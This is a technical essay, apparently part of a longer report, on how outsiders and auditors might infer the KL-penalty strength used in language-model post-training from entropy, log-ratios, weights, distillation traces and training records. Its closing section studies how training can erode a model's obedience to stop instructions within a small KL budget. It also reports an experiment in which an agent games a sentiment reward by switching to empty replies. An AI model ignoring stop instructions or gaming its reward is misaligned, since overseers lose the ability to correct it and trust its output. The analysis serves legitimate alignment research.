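Rare answers can disappear even when nobody selects or rewards particular answers. Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). Karouzos and colleagues cite that paper for the gradual loss of a distribution's tails when models train on the output of earlier models.

When each model is trained on samples from the previous one, an answer can disappear permanently. Suppose a developer draws 20 answers from the reference model in the running example and trains a new model that reproduces their frequencies exactly. Each later model is trained the same way on 20 answers from the one before it. Answer D has a probability of 0.1, so there is a 12% chance that the first 20 answers don't include it. Once a sample omits D, no later model can produce it.

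The chance that two answers from the same model differ is initially 0.70. On average, each generation reduces it by a twentieth, so after ten generations it is 0.42. Eventually only one answer is left. It is A in 40% of runs and D in 10%, matching their original probabilities, because the process favours no answer over another. Chance alone causes the collapse, so there is no β to infer from it.

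Real data changes the outcome. The next table gives the average chance that two answers differ after very many generations of this process.

| Training data for each new model | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 0 |
| 90% the previous model's output, 10% fresh samples from the original distribution | 0.55 |
| 50% of each | 0.65 |
| The original 20 examples and all later output | 0.64 |

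In the second and third rows, fresh data keeps reintroducing answers that the models have lost. In the last row, the developer never discards old data, so each new batch of 20 is a smaller share of the total and has less influence. Ferbach and colleagues similarly found, in their work on curated data, that mixing in reference data limited how far their models could drift.

This model is far simpler than language-model training. With a million examples per generation instead of 20, the losses from chance would be negligible for common answers, although very rare ones could still vanish. A language model also generalizes across prompts, so it can produce an answer it never saw for a given prompt. Lowering the sampling temperature in each generation would increase the losses, because it makes common answers more common every time instead of leaving the outcome to chance.

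### AI-written text in the reference model

Models can also train on generated text before post-training begins. Some gets in by accident, because pretraining data includes web pages that people have written with language models, and developers also add some deliberately. The Olmo team trained its base models on a further 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training, a stage called midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues say they intentionally included instruction data and reasoning traces in this stage to prepare the model for post-training.

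Synthetic training data can affect later training. Ettinger and colleagues compared two early midtrained models, and the one with too little reasoning data did not learn to write longer solutions during reinforcement learning. They did not report how midtraining changed the base model's entropy. Karouzos and colleagues used the midtrained model as their baseline, so their percentages exclude any diversity lost by the end of midtraining.

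In the running example, suppose half of the relevant pretraining text follows the original reference distribution and half comes from the narrower trained model. A new base model that learns this mixture gives the four answers probabilities of 0.592, 0.204, 0.136 and 0.068. Its entropy is 1.09 nats, compared with 1.28 for the original reference. As with narrowing from an earlier SFT stage, a KL penalty would preserve this reduced entropy, and a stronger penalty would keep the final model's entropy closer to 1.09 nats.

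If the developer uses this model as the reference and trains with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for the rest, reaching the same probabilities as before (0.784, 0.108, 0.072 and 0.036) requires β = 1.09, nearly twice the 0.59 needed with the original reference. The same final entropy therefore corresponds to a stronger penalty when earlier models' output has already narrowed the reference.

AI-written training text doesn't always lower a base model's entropy. If it favours answers that are rare in human writing, adding it to human text can make the training data more varied. The model may also learn to distinguish the two kinds of text, so that its output is narrow after a prompt that looks like a chatbot conversation and varied after the opening of a novel. The entropy an outsider measures would then depend on the prompts they chose.

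Access to the base model doesn't remove the difficulty. In the example, entropy drops by 0.35 nats from the base model to the released model, and by 0.54 nats from the original distribution to the released model. The first figure leaves out narrowing that happened before post-training, and using the second would wrongly attribute that narrowing to post-training.

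## What further tests of the released model can separate

Many training histories can produce the same output entropy, so telling them apart requires other measurements. Depending on the access a developer allows, an outsider can compare single answers with the reference model's, compare success rates across prompts, compare weights, or look for traces of another model's text. Each test rules out some histories, but all depend on measurements that are easy to get wrong.

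### Measuring a model from outside

Some interfaces return only text, and others also return the probabilities of the top few tokens. Suppose one shows only the two most likely answers in the running example, with probabilities of 0.784 and 0.108. If one other answer has the remaining 0.108, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If 50,000 tokens share it evenly, the entropy is 1.84 nats.

The sampling settings may also be unknown. The reference model's output at a temperature of 0.26 has the same entropy, 0.74 nats, as the trained model's at temperature 1. Even known settings can distort a comparison. The entropy gap between the running example's two models grows from 0.54 to 0.85 nats at the temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 that Karouzos and colleagues used.

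An outsider who sees only text has to estimate entropy from how often each answer appears. With 16 samples, the estimate can't exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats, which it reaches when all the samples differ. A model with 1,000 equally likely answers has an entropy of 6.9 nats and one with a million has 13.8, but 16 samples would usually give 2.77 for both. The estimate is also too low on average when there are few possible answers. In the running example, the average estimate from 16 samples is 1.18 nats for the reference model and 0.63 for the trained one, while the true entropies are 1.28 and 0.74. Any single estimate of the trained model's entropy also has a random error of roughly a quarter of a nat. If the interface returns the probability of every sampled token, the outsider can instead average −ln π(y) over whole answers, which removes the bias and the ceiling but not the random error.

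Different measures of diversity can also disagree. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguish diversity in a model's token predictions from diversity in the text it generates, and find that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. In the path-finding task of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, adding a diversity reward to GRPO made the model use more distinct strategies, but its token entropy was indistinguishable from that of a model trained without the reward. Karouzos and colleagues found that the effective number of distinct answers among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 for the Olmo base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models, while variety of wording held steady or rose.

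The diversity ranking of models can reverse when only good answers count. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked models to write programs for 108 open-ended tasks and treated two programs as equivalent if they gave the same output on every test input. Models trained with DPO, PPO or GRPO often looked less diverse on measures that ignore quality. But they produced more distinct working programs, because far more of their programs ran at all, even though the working programs were less varied. Measures that ignore quality are more relevant to questions about the KL penalty, because the penalty applies to good and bad outputs alike.

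Shypula and colleagues also warn that the share of distinct answers depends on the number of samples. For the running example's reference model, that share averages 0.64 with four samples and 0.24 with 16, so two studies using different sample counts could report very different diversity for the same model.

### The full distribution and the reference model

With open weights, an outsider can compute the probability of any answer under both the released model and the reference model. At the penalized optimum, the log of the ratio of these two probabilities equals the answer's reward divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Subtracting one answer's log-ratio from another's removes the constant. In the running example, A's log-ratio is 1.69 higher than the others', and this difference equals A's reward advantage divided by β.

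The log-ratios are much more informative than entropy because they show which answers training favoured and how strongly, though not β itself. For example, a reward for D can also bring the entropy to 0.74 nats, but then D has the positive log-ratio.

If the developer has published the reward, the outsider can solve for β, but only by assuming that training reached the optimum of the exact objective. Several other procedures produce the same log-ratios, including 169 steps with no penalty, best-of-3 selection, and GRPO with β = 1.43. Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't always use an explicit KL penalty, but they consider the formula for the penalized optimum reasonable because training starts from the base model and rarely runs to convergence, so the model usually stays close to the base. The formula may be a fair description of the trained model, but a β fitted this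 way measures how far training went and may not correspond to any coefficient in the developer's code.

The outsider also needs the right reference model, which is often a supervised fine-tuned model that the developer hasn't released. If supervised fine-tuning had already raised A's probability to 0.592, penalized training would have contributed a tilt of only 0.92. An outsider with only the base model would measure a tilt of 1.69 and attribute all of it to reinforcement learning.

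### Ratios among equally good answers

At the penalized optimum, answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds. In the running example, B and D are both wrong, and their odds are 3 to 1 before and after training. Other ways of reaching about the same entropy give different odds:

| Training history | Entropy (nats) | Odds of B against D before | Odds of B against D after |
|---|---|---|---|
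| KL-penalized training to its optimum | 0.74 | 3 | 3 |
| Best-of-3 with a pass/fail score | 0.74 | 3 | 3 |
| No penalty, natural gradient, stopped early | 0.74 | 3 | 3 |
| No penalty, ordinary gradient, stopped early | 0.75 | 3 | 2.1 |
| DPO on A and B only, with most probability displaced to C | 0.74 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Typicality bias, all answers equally useful | 0.75 | 3 | 69 |
| Reference probabilities raised to a power of about 3.9 | 0.74 | 3 | 74 |
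| Distillation from the trained model into a different base model | 0.74 | 0.5 | 3 |

If the odds are unchanged, the outsider can reject the last five rows. That leaves penalized training, with any combination of reward and β that gives the same tilt, and two histories with no penalty.

If there are more than two equally good answers, the outsider can plot each answer's log-probability under the released model against its log-probability under the reference. Penalized training gives a line with a slope of 1, raising the reference to a power of 3.9 gives a slope of 3.9, and typicality bias gives a slope of 1 + α/β. Hidden sampling settings can make the measured slope wrong, though. If an interface applies a temperature of 0.6 to the released model but not to the reference, a true slope of 1 appears as 1.67, and odds of 3 to 1 appear as 6.2 to 1.

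The odds can change even if the developer used a KL penalty. The outsider may be wrong that the two answers earned the same reward, since many developers also reward format or penalize length. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of only 0.0011 triples the odds. The test is therefore least reliable when the penalty is weak, which is the case the outsider most wants to detect.

A change in the odds between two correct answers doesn't identify the method either, since both self-distillation and the ordinary gradient can cause one.

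The test needs many samples if the interface hides probabilities. In 1,000 answers from the trained model, B appears about 108 times and D about 36 times, so their log odds have a standard error of 0.19. That is precise enough to distinguish odds of 3 to 1 from 74 to 1, but not to reliably distinguish them from 2.1 to 1. Long answers rarely repeat exactly, so the outsider has to group them by strategy and assume that every answer in a group earned the same reward.

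### Success rates across prompts

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) on every prompt. Most other methods multiply the odds by a factor that depends on the reference model's success rate. The table gives the multiplier for four methods, three of which give A the same probability, 0.784, when that rate is 0.4.

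| Base success rate | Penalized training, β = 0.59 | Best-of-4 | 64% correct answers mixed with 36% ordinary samples | GRPO, β = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 18.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.40 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.50 | 5.4 | 15.0 | 4.6 | No limit below near-certain success |

On a single prompt with a base success rate of 0.4, penalized training and the mixed dataset are indistinguishable. With several prompts at different base rates, they are easy to tell apart because the multiplier for the mixed dataset falls sharply as the base rate rises. The multiplier for best-of-4 rises with the base rate.

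A constant multiplier is therefore evidence against both best-of-n with a fixed n and a fixed mixture of filtered and ordinary samples. But it doesn't show that training used a penalty. A filter that keeps every correct answer and 18% of the wrong ones also multiplies the odds by 5.4 on every prompt. So does a 169-step run without a penalty, if every prompt receives the same number of updates. Both the filter and the run also preserve the odds of B against D, so they pass the ratio test.

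GRPO makes the test harder to interpret because GRPO's effective tilt depends on the success rate. With β = 1.43, the multiplier varies widely, and at a base rate of 0.5 success rises almost to 1. With β = 2, the multipliers at base rates of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 are 3.1, 2.7 and 3.3, and measurement error could easily make them look constant. Varying multipliers are therefore compatible with a KL penalty, and GRPO can produce multipliers that look constant. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes GRPO as the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models, so this problem is probably common.

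Measuring the multipliers also takes care. A prompt with a 10% success rate yields only one or two correct answers in 16 samples, so the estimate of the odds is typically off by a factor of more than two. The outsider must average over many prompts, using one set of samples to sort prompts by base success rate and a fresh set to calculate the multipliers. Otherwise, prompts that looked hard only because of bad luck would seem to have improved. Real models also share parameters across prompts, so training on easy problems changes success on hard ones, which would make the columns in the table less distinct.

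### Differences in the weights

If a developer publishes the weights from before and after training, an outsider can compare them one by one. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a range of public models. Reinforcement learning, in which the paper includes DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

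This looks like a way to identify the training method. But their further comparisons point to a different cause:

| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| A GRPO variant with a KL penalty | 69.8% |
| The same variant without a KL penalty | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers | 91.2% |
| Repeated rounds of such fine-tuning (RAFT++) | 69.4% |
| DPO on text similar to the model's own output | 81.4% |
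| DPO on text unlike the model's own output | 7.7% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the number of weights that change depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes. If most weights are unchanged, the last stage probably wasn't supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar text, such as another model's reasoning. It could still have been rejection sampling. The test is almost useless for inferring the KL penalty, which changed the share of unchanged weights by one percentage point.

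Later work revised the numbers but found the same contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Models usually store weights in BF16, in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. The fixed tolerance Mukherjee and colleagues used can therefore overcount or undercount changes, as *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Using a tolerance proportional to each weight, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged after supervised fine-tuning and 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists a supervised model with 21.8% unchanged, still well below the range for reinforcement learning.

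Miahi and Belilovsky explain why so few weights appear to change. In BF16, a weight changes only if an update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a typical update to a weight of 0.01 is about 13 times too small. Training software keeps a more precise copy in which small updates accumulate, but a weight whose updates partly cancel may never reach the next BF16 value. In their experiments, which used no KL penalty, about 99% of the weights looked the same from one step to the next, although nearly all of them received a nonzero gradient. A KL penalty therefore can't have kept these weights in place.

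The share of unchanged weights therefore depends heavily on learning rate and number format. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *Sparsity Curse* finds that more weights change as reinforcement learning continues. An outsider who saw many changed weights might suspect a weak penalty when the developer had only trained for longer or used a higher learning rate.

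The location of the changed weights is weak evidence of how a model was trained. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained by reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on different data and with different algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that the starting model largely determines where changes appear.

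Any such comparison also needs a baseline for ordinary variation between runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), which studies a model's internal activations instead of its weights, requires the difference between the base and trained models to exceed the difference between two runs that vary only in their random seed. By that standard, no one could use the one-point effect of the KL penalty on weights without repeated runs. An outsider also needs the model from just before reinforcement learning. If supervised fine-tuning came first and only the base model is public, the many changes from fine-tuning will hide the few from reinforcement learning.

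### Traces of a teacher

Evidence of distillation would suggest another explanation for low entropy, since a student can inherit low entropy from its teacher. Some detection methods need only the student's text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher, but that students imitate their teacher's preferred part-of-speech patterns. Their method chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so it can't identify a teacher that isn't on the list.

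Detection is easier if the teacher's developer has added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a detector that caught 96% to 100% of students for each of four teachers, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of models by chance. When the threshold was tightened to 0.1%, the detector caught 45% of students in one setting, while an existing method caught 1.3%. The detector can't help if the teacher had no watermark.

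*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires the student's token probabilities and an earlier model from the same line, but no watermark. The test collects answers from each candidate teacher and measures how much more likely they are, per token, under the student than under the earlier model. The candidate with the largest average gain is the suspected teacher. The comparison with the earlier model is essential because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict.

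When the true teacher was among the candidates, this method identified it for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained. It also picked out DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. But with only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. Many companies hide or summarize their models' reasoning, so the method may fail for the teachers that outsiders most want to check.

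Deciding whether any listed candidate was the teacher is harder, because the leading candidate must beat the runner-up by more than some threshold. With thresholds set on other students of the same teachers, the method detected the teacher for 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 students of two reasoning models but only one of seven students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Rawat and colleagues then removed the true teacher from the list to test whether the method would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It did so in none of the 19 cases when the threshold came from students of the same teacher, and in five when it came only from students of other teachers.

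Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the teacher is on the list. With a detection rate of 13 in 19 and a false-alarm rate of 5 in 19, a positive result raises that probability to 72%. This figure applies only to models that had a teacher. Every student in the experiment was distilled from one of three models, so the 19 cases don't show how often the method would give a positive result for a model that had no teacher.

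A positive result also can't show that distillation caused the drop in entropy. In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after the student had trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers. A model trained on a little of another model's text could therefore show a clear trace of that teacher even if it lost most of its diversity in a later stage of reinforcement learning.

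Distillation chains make the KL penalty even harder to infer. Rawat and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, one of the two teachers of Olmo's Think models, and found preliminary evidence that its most likely teacher was DeepSeek-R1. If this is right, both of Think's teachers trace back partly to the same source, and the relevant KL penalties were applied two or three models back, with a different reference model at each step.

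### Reconstructing the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a system's behaviour to estimate the reward it was trained to maximize. If it could recover the reward in the developer's units, an outsider with the log-ratios could solve for β, at least for a model trained to its optimum.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models with PPO and a KL term to write less toxic text. They then paired non-toxic outputs from each trained model with toxic outputs from before this training, and fitted a reward model to score the non-toxic text higher. The reconstructed rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

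The rewards were far less consistent in size. For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these versions classified text about equally well but gave scores of different sizes. Some mostly penalized toxic text, while others mostly rewarded non-toxic text. The average gap between the scores for toxic and non-toxic text was 10 points for the smaller Pythia model and 26 for the larger. Some of that difference probably came from the researchers' own settings, which required a minimum margin of 5 points for the smaller model and 10 for the larger, so it doesn't mean that the larger model had a stronger reward or a weaker penalty.

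Joselowitz and colleagues see this ambiguity as a strength, because it allows several plausible readings of what people prefer. They also suggest reducing the ambiguity by limiting the range of the rewards. That would make reconstructions easier to compare, but it sets the scale by convention and can't recover the scale the developer used.

A reconstructed reward can be useful even if its scale is wrong, because anyone who reuses it can choose a new β to suit its scale. When Joselowitz and colleagues used theirs to retrain the smaller model from its supervised version, the share of toxic output fell from 5.6% to 4.1%, close to the 4.2% achieved with the original reward. This result confirms that the reconstruction captured roughly what the original training favoured, but it does not reveal the original β.

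Better algorithms or larger models wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because the optimal model stays the same when the reward and β are multiplied by the same positive number. It also stays the same when the same amount is added to every reward for a prompt, or when part of the reward moves from one token to another without changing any answer's total.

The inferred rewards also depend on the choice of reference model. Suppose an outsider doesn't have the running example's reference model and assumes that all four answers started out equally likely. From the trained probabilities, they would infer that B's reward was 1.10β higher than D's, although both rewards were zero. With the true reference model, they would find that B and D had equal rewards, but they would still know A's lead in reward only as a multiple of β.

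## What training records can separate

The developer has logs, code, data, saved copies of the model, and the reward itself, which inverse reinforcement learning can't recover in the developer's units. An auditor with these records could rule out many training histories that are consistent with the model's output. The auditor could also read β from the code, though the code doesn't show how much effect β had.

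### Checkpoints from each stage

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. An auditor can measure entropy at the checkpoints before and after each stage to find the stage in which it fell. If most of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, which has no KL term, a weak KL penalty wasn't the main cause. The checkpoint from the start of reinforcement learning is the right reference model for that stage, unless the developer replaced the reference later.

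The amount of diversity lost to reinforcement learning can depend on the task. In Olmo's Instruct line, Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning removed 5% of the base model's diversity on average over 15 tasks, but 37% on a set of school mathematics problems. Stage checkpoints alone aren't enough to identify the cause of such a loss, because the reward, the number of steps and any penalty all act within the same stage.

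### Regressing log-ratios on the reward

The reward function lets an auditor measure the tilt. At the penalized optimum, the log-ratio for answer y to prompt x is

ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = θ r(x, y) − ln Z(x), with θ = 1/β.

This is the equation of a straight line with slope θ. The auditor can find θ by sampling answers, scoring them with the developer's reward function and regressing the log-ratios on the scores.

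In the running example, answer A has a reward of 1 and a log-ratio of 0.67, and the other three have a reward of 0 and a log-ratio of −1.02. All four points lie exactly on a line of log-ratio against reward with slope 1.69. If training reached its optimum, β is 1/1.69, or 0.59. But 169 steps of size 0.01 with no penalty give the same slope and the same exact fit.

Each prompt needs its own intercept, because Z depends on the prompt. Suppose the auditor pools answers to two prompts, one that the reference model gets right 90% of the time and one that it gets right 10% of the time. The true slope is 1.69 for both, but a single line fitted to equal numbers of the released model's answers to each prompt has a slope of 0.84. That implies a β of 1.20, twice the correct value.

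The regression must also use the same scores as training. Gao and colleagues, for example, recentred and rescaled their reward scores after the experiments to make them comparable, and a regression on the rescaled scores would give a different θ. With GRPO, the auditor should regress on the advantages. In the running example, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 2.43 at the end of training, so the slope is 0.70 and the implied β is 1.43, as it should be for GRPO with the exact KL penalty.

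A reward with several levels can rule out some training histories that a pass/fail reward can't. Suppose A scores 1, B scores 0.5, and C and D score 0. Best-of-3 selection still gives A a probability of 0.784, but the log-ratio now rises by 1.95 between scores of 0 and 0.5 and by only 1.14 between 0.5 and 1. Penalized training to its optimum would give a straight line, so the bend is evidence against it. A short unpenalized run under the natural gradient also gives a straight line for any reward, so adding levels doesn't separate it from penalized training.

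Real points will scatter around the line. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* notes that the neural network may not be able to represent the optimal distribution, in which case training can only approach it.

### Whether training had converged

To choose between 1/β and a short run, the auditor needs to know whether the tilt was still growing at the end. Checkpoints from within the stage can show this. Let f be the final tilt and h the tilt halfway through the steps. Under the natural gradient with a constant step size, the earlier formula for θ gives

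β = (1 − q²)/f, where q = f/h − 1.

Without a penalty, f is twice h, so q is 1 and β is 0. The table applies the formula to three runs that end with the same four probabilities.

| Run | Tilt halfway | Final tilt | β from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 169 equal steps | 0.85 | 1.69 | 0 |
| β = 0.5, 375 equal steps | 1.22 | 1.69 | 0.5 |
| No penalty, 339 steps that shrink steadily to zero | 1.27 | 1.69 | 0.52 |

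The formula separates the first two runs, which no test of the finished model could do. It fails on the third because a shrinking step size slows the growth just as a penalty does. An auditor who has the step-size schedule can correct this by using the checkpoint where the step sizes so far add up to half their final total. The tilt at that checkpoint is 0.85, and the formula correctly gives zero. Real training follows the ordinary gradient with noisy samples, so estimates of β would be much rougher than these.

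Logs of the KL divergence can substitute for checkpoints and take less storage, but they have the same weakness, since a step size near zero can flatten the curve just as a strong penalty can. The auditor must also check which reference the log uses. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it replaced the reference every 400 steps, so a log of the divergence from the current reference would fall back to zero each time and wouldn't show the total drift.

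### Code, data and retraining

The training code contains β and the details that determine its effect, such as the estimator, the reference model and the reward normalization. A β set in the code may still have no average effect, because Shah and colleagues showed that this happens with one common placement of the penalty. Before training any language model, they compared estimators on a model of short binary sequences, small enough to calculate the gradient exactly. An auditor could run a developer's penalty code through the same test.

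Data records show which teachers wrote the training text and which prompts and answers the developer removed. Before reinforcement learning on the smaller Think model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped any prompt with more than five correct answers. A prompt that the model solved 80% of the time therefore had about an 80% chance of removal. Outsiders who measure the model's entropy on easy questions may be using the kind of prompt that was mostly left out of reinforcement learning.

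Because the post-training data were public, Karouzos and colleagues could also search them for test questions. The overlap was at most 2% for nine of their 15 tasks, but 7% to 30% for the other six. Without the data, nobody could tell whether answers to the overlapping questions varied little because of memorization.

Retraining a small model at several values of β, with everything else fixed, tests the whole account. The next table gives the running example's predictions for the four values of β that Shah and colleagues used, first for 169-step runs and then for runs that continue to the optimum.

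| β | Tilt, 169 steps | Entropy, 169 steps (nats) | Tilt at optimum | Entropy at optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.62 | 0.77 | 20 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.79 | 10 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 1 | 1.01 |

If the retrained models behave like the short runs, training length explains most of the drop in entropy, and the developer's choice between a β of 0.05 and 0.1 hardly mattered. If they behave like the converged runs, β matters a great deal.

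Such a sweep, with four values of β and three random seeds for each, would take about 72 days of training on Olmo's 7-billion-parameter Think model. The original reinforcement-learning run took about 15 days, but Ettinger and colleagues repeated it in six with faster software, and the estimate assumes that speed. They say that cost kept them from testing every choice of data and algorithm. A smaller model would need less compute, but its response to β might differ, as it did in the DPO experiments with Pythia.

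| Record | What it identifies | What stays confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from each stage | Where entropy fell, and the right reference model | Reward, training length and penalty within a stage |
| Reward function | The tilt θ | A converged penalty and a short run |
| Checkpoints within a stage, step sizes and KL logs | Whether the tilt was still growing | Faults in the penalty code |
| Training code and settings | β and the penalty actually applied | How much β changed this particular model |
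| Data records | Teachers, filters and fixed winners | How the teachers themselves were trained |
| Retraining at several values of β | The effect of β in this pipeline | Whether a larger model would respond in the same way |

### What developers disclose in 2026

Olmo 3 comes closest to having a full set of records. Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoints, data, code and training logs, and they describe how each reward works. For example, mathematics answers score 1 or 0, while another language model grades chat answers from 0 to 1. An auditor could run the whole regression with these records. But the team used no KL penalty, so any positive slope would wrongly imply a nonzero β. For the previous generation, which did use a penalty, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a β of 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

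DeepSeek released less material but reported many settings. For R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a learning rate of 0.000003, 16 answers per question, 32 questions per step, the β of 0.001 and the number of steps. The reward is the sum of a correctness score and a format score, weighted equally. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 itself, DeepSeek set the clipping limit to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so a token's probability could rise to 11 times its value at sampling before clipping took effect.

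Even so, β = 0.001 doesn't describe how far R1 could move from its base model. R1 went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, rejection sampling with more fine-tuning, and another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of those steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward model's errors. To separate the effects of these stages, an auditor would need the three intermediate models the paper calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

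Closed developers publish far less. The GPT-4 technical report (2023) says OpenAI fine-tuned the model with RLHF but gives no further details of the training method. The system cards that these companies issue with new models typically describe training in general terms and report test results, not optimizer settings.

The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure, but mostly to regulators. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. It must cover training methods, key design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for, and how the developer obtained and filtered the data. A KL coefficient could count as a key design choice, but the Act doesn't name it, and the documentation doesn't have to include checkpoints or reward functions. The European Commission can request access to source code when it evaluates a model.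 The public gets only a summary of the training content.

Outside evaluators may see more. In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the last restriction more narrowly, as redactions of certain architecture details. A KL coefficient is a training setting, not part of the architecture, so METR can probably see it, though neither article mentions training settings.

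OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation. That would cover most of the records in the table. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, and they would need to examine rewards to answer it.

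But OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed models, periods and questions, and may withhold material to protect intellectual property, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can also restrict which supporting evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo could therefore learn β but be unable to publish it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

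### What a known β would not settle

Even if an auditor learned β and found that the penalty was strong and correctly applied, this wouldn't show that the model's deference to human correction survived training. Gao and colleagues warn that very small but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

For example, suppose one training prompt in a thousand includes an instruction to stop, and the reference model obeys it 99% of the time. If training reduces that to 1%, the divergence on that prompt is 4.5 nats, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.0045 nats, which is too small a change to notice in the KL log.

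Whether β = 0.59 prevents this depends on the reward. At the optimum, the model still obeys 95% of the time if finishing the task instead of stopping earns 1 point, but only about four times in a million if it earns 10.

Another difficulty is that the reference model only imitates the people whose behaviour the developer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that closeness to the imitation doesn't guarantee closeness to the people. If the people would never ignore an instruction to stop, but the imitation has a 0.1% chance of ignoring it, a model identical to the imitation has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

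They then prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts people well, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then pursues reward without restraint. Past data can't distinguish the two. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant is only slightly longer, so the imitator must assign it meaningful probability. A trained model can then adopt the variant's behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of roughly the extra length in bits, however long the behaviour continues. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, which it does extremely slowly.

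The one-time penalty matters for long tasks because later gains can offset it. At β = 0.59, a switch that adds 20 nats of KL divergence reduces reward by 11.8 points. If the switch gains half a point at every later turn, it makes up for the penalty after 24 turns.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this pattern in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The original Mixtral played the student and served as the reference. A fixed KL penalty either prevented learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy, so they capped the KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

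With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, which played the teacher, used much of the budget early to switch to empty replies. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the agent made this switch only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent. The conversations were 256 tokens long, so even the larger budget averages less than 0.1 nats per token. In longer conversations with the same 20-nat budget, a larger share of the teacher's replies were empty.

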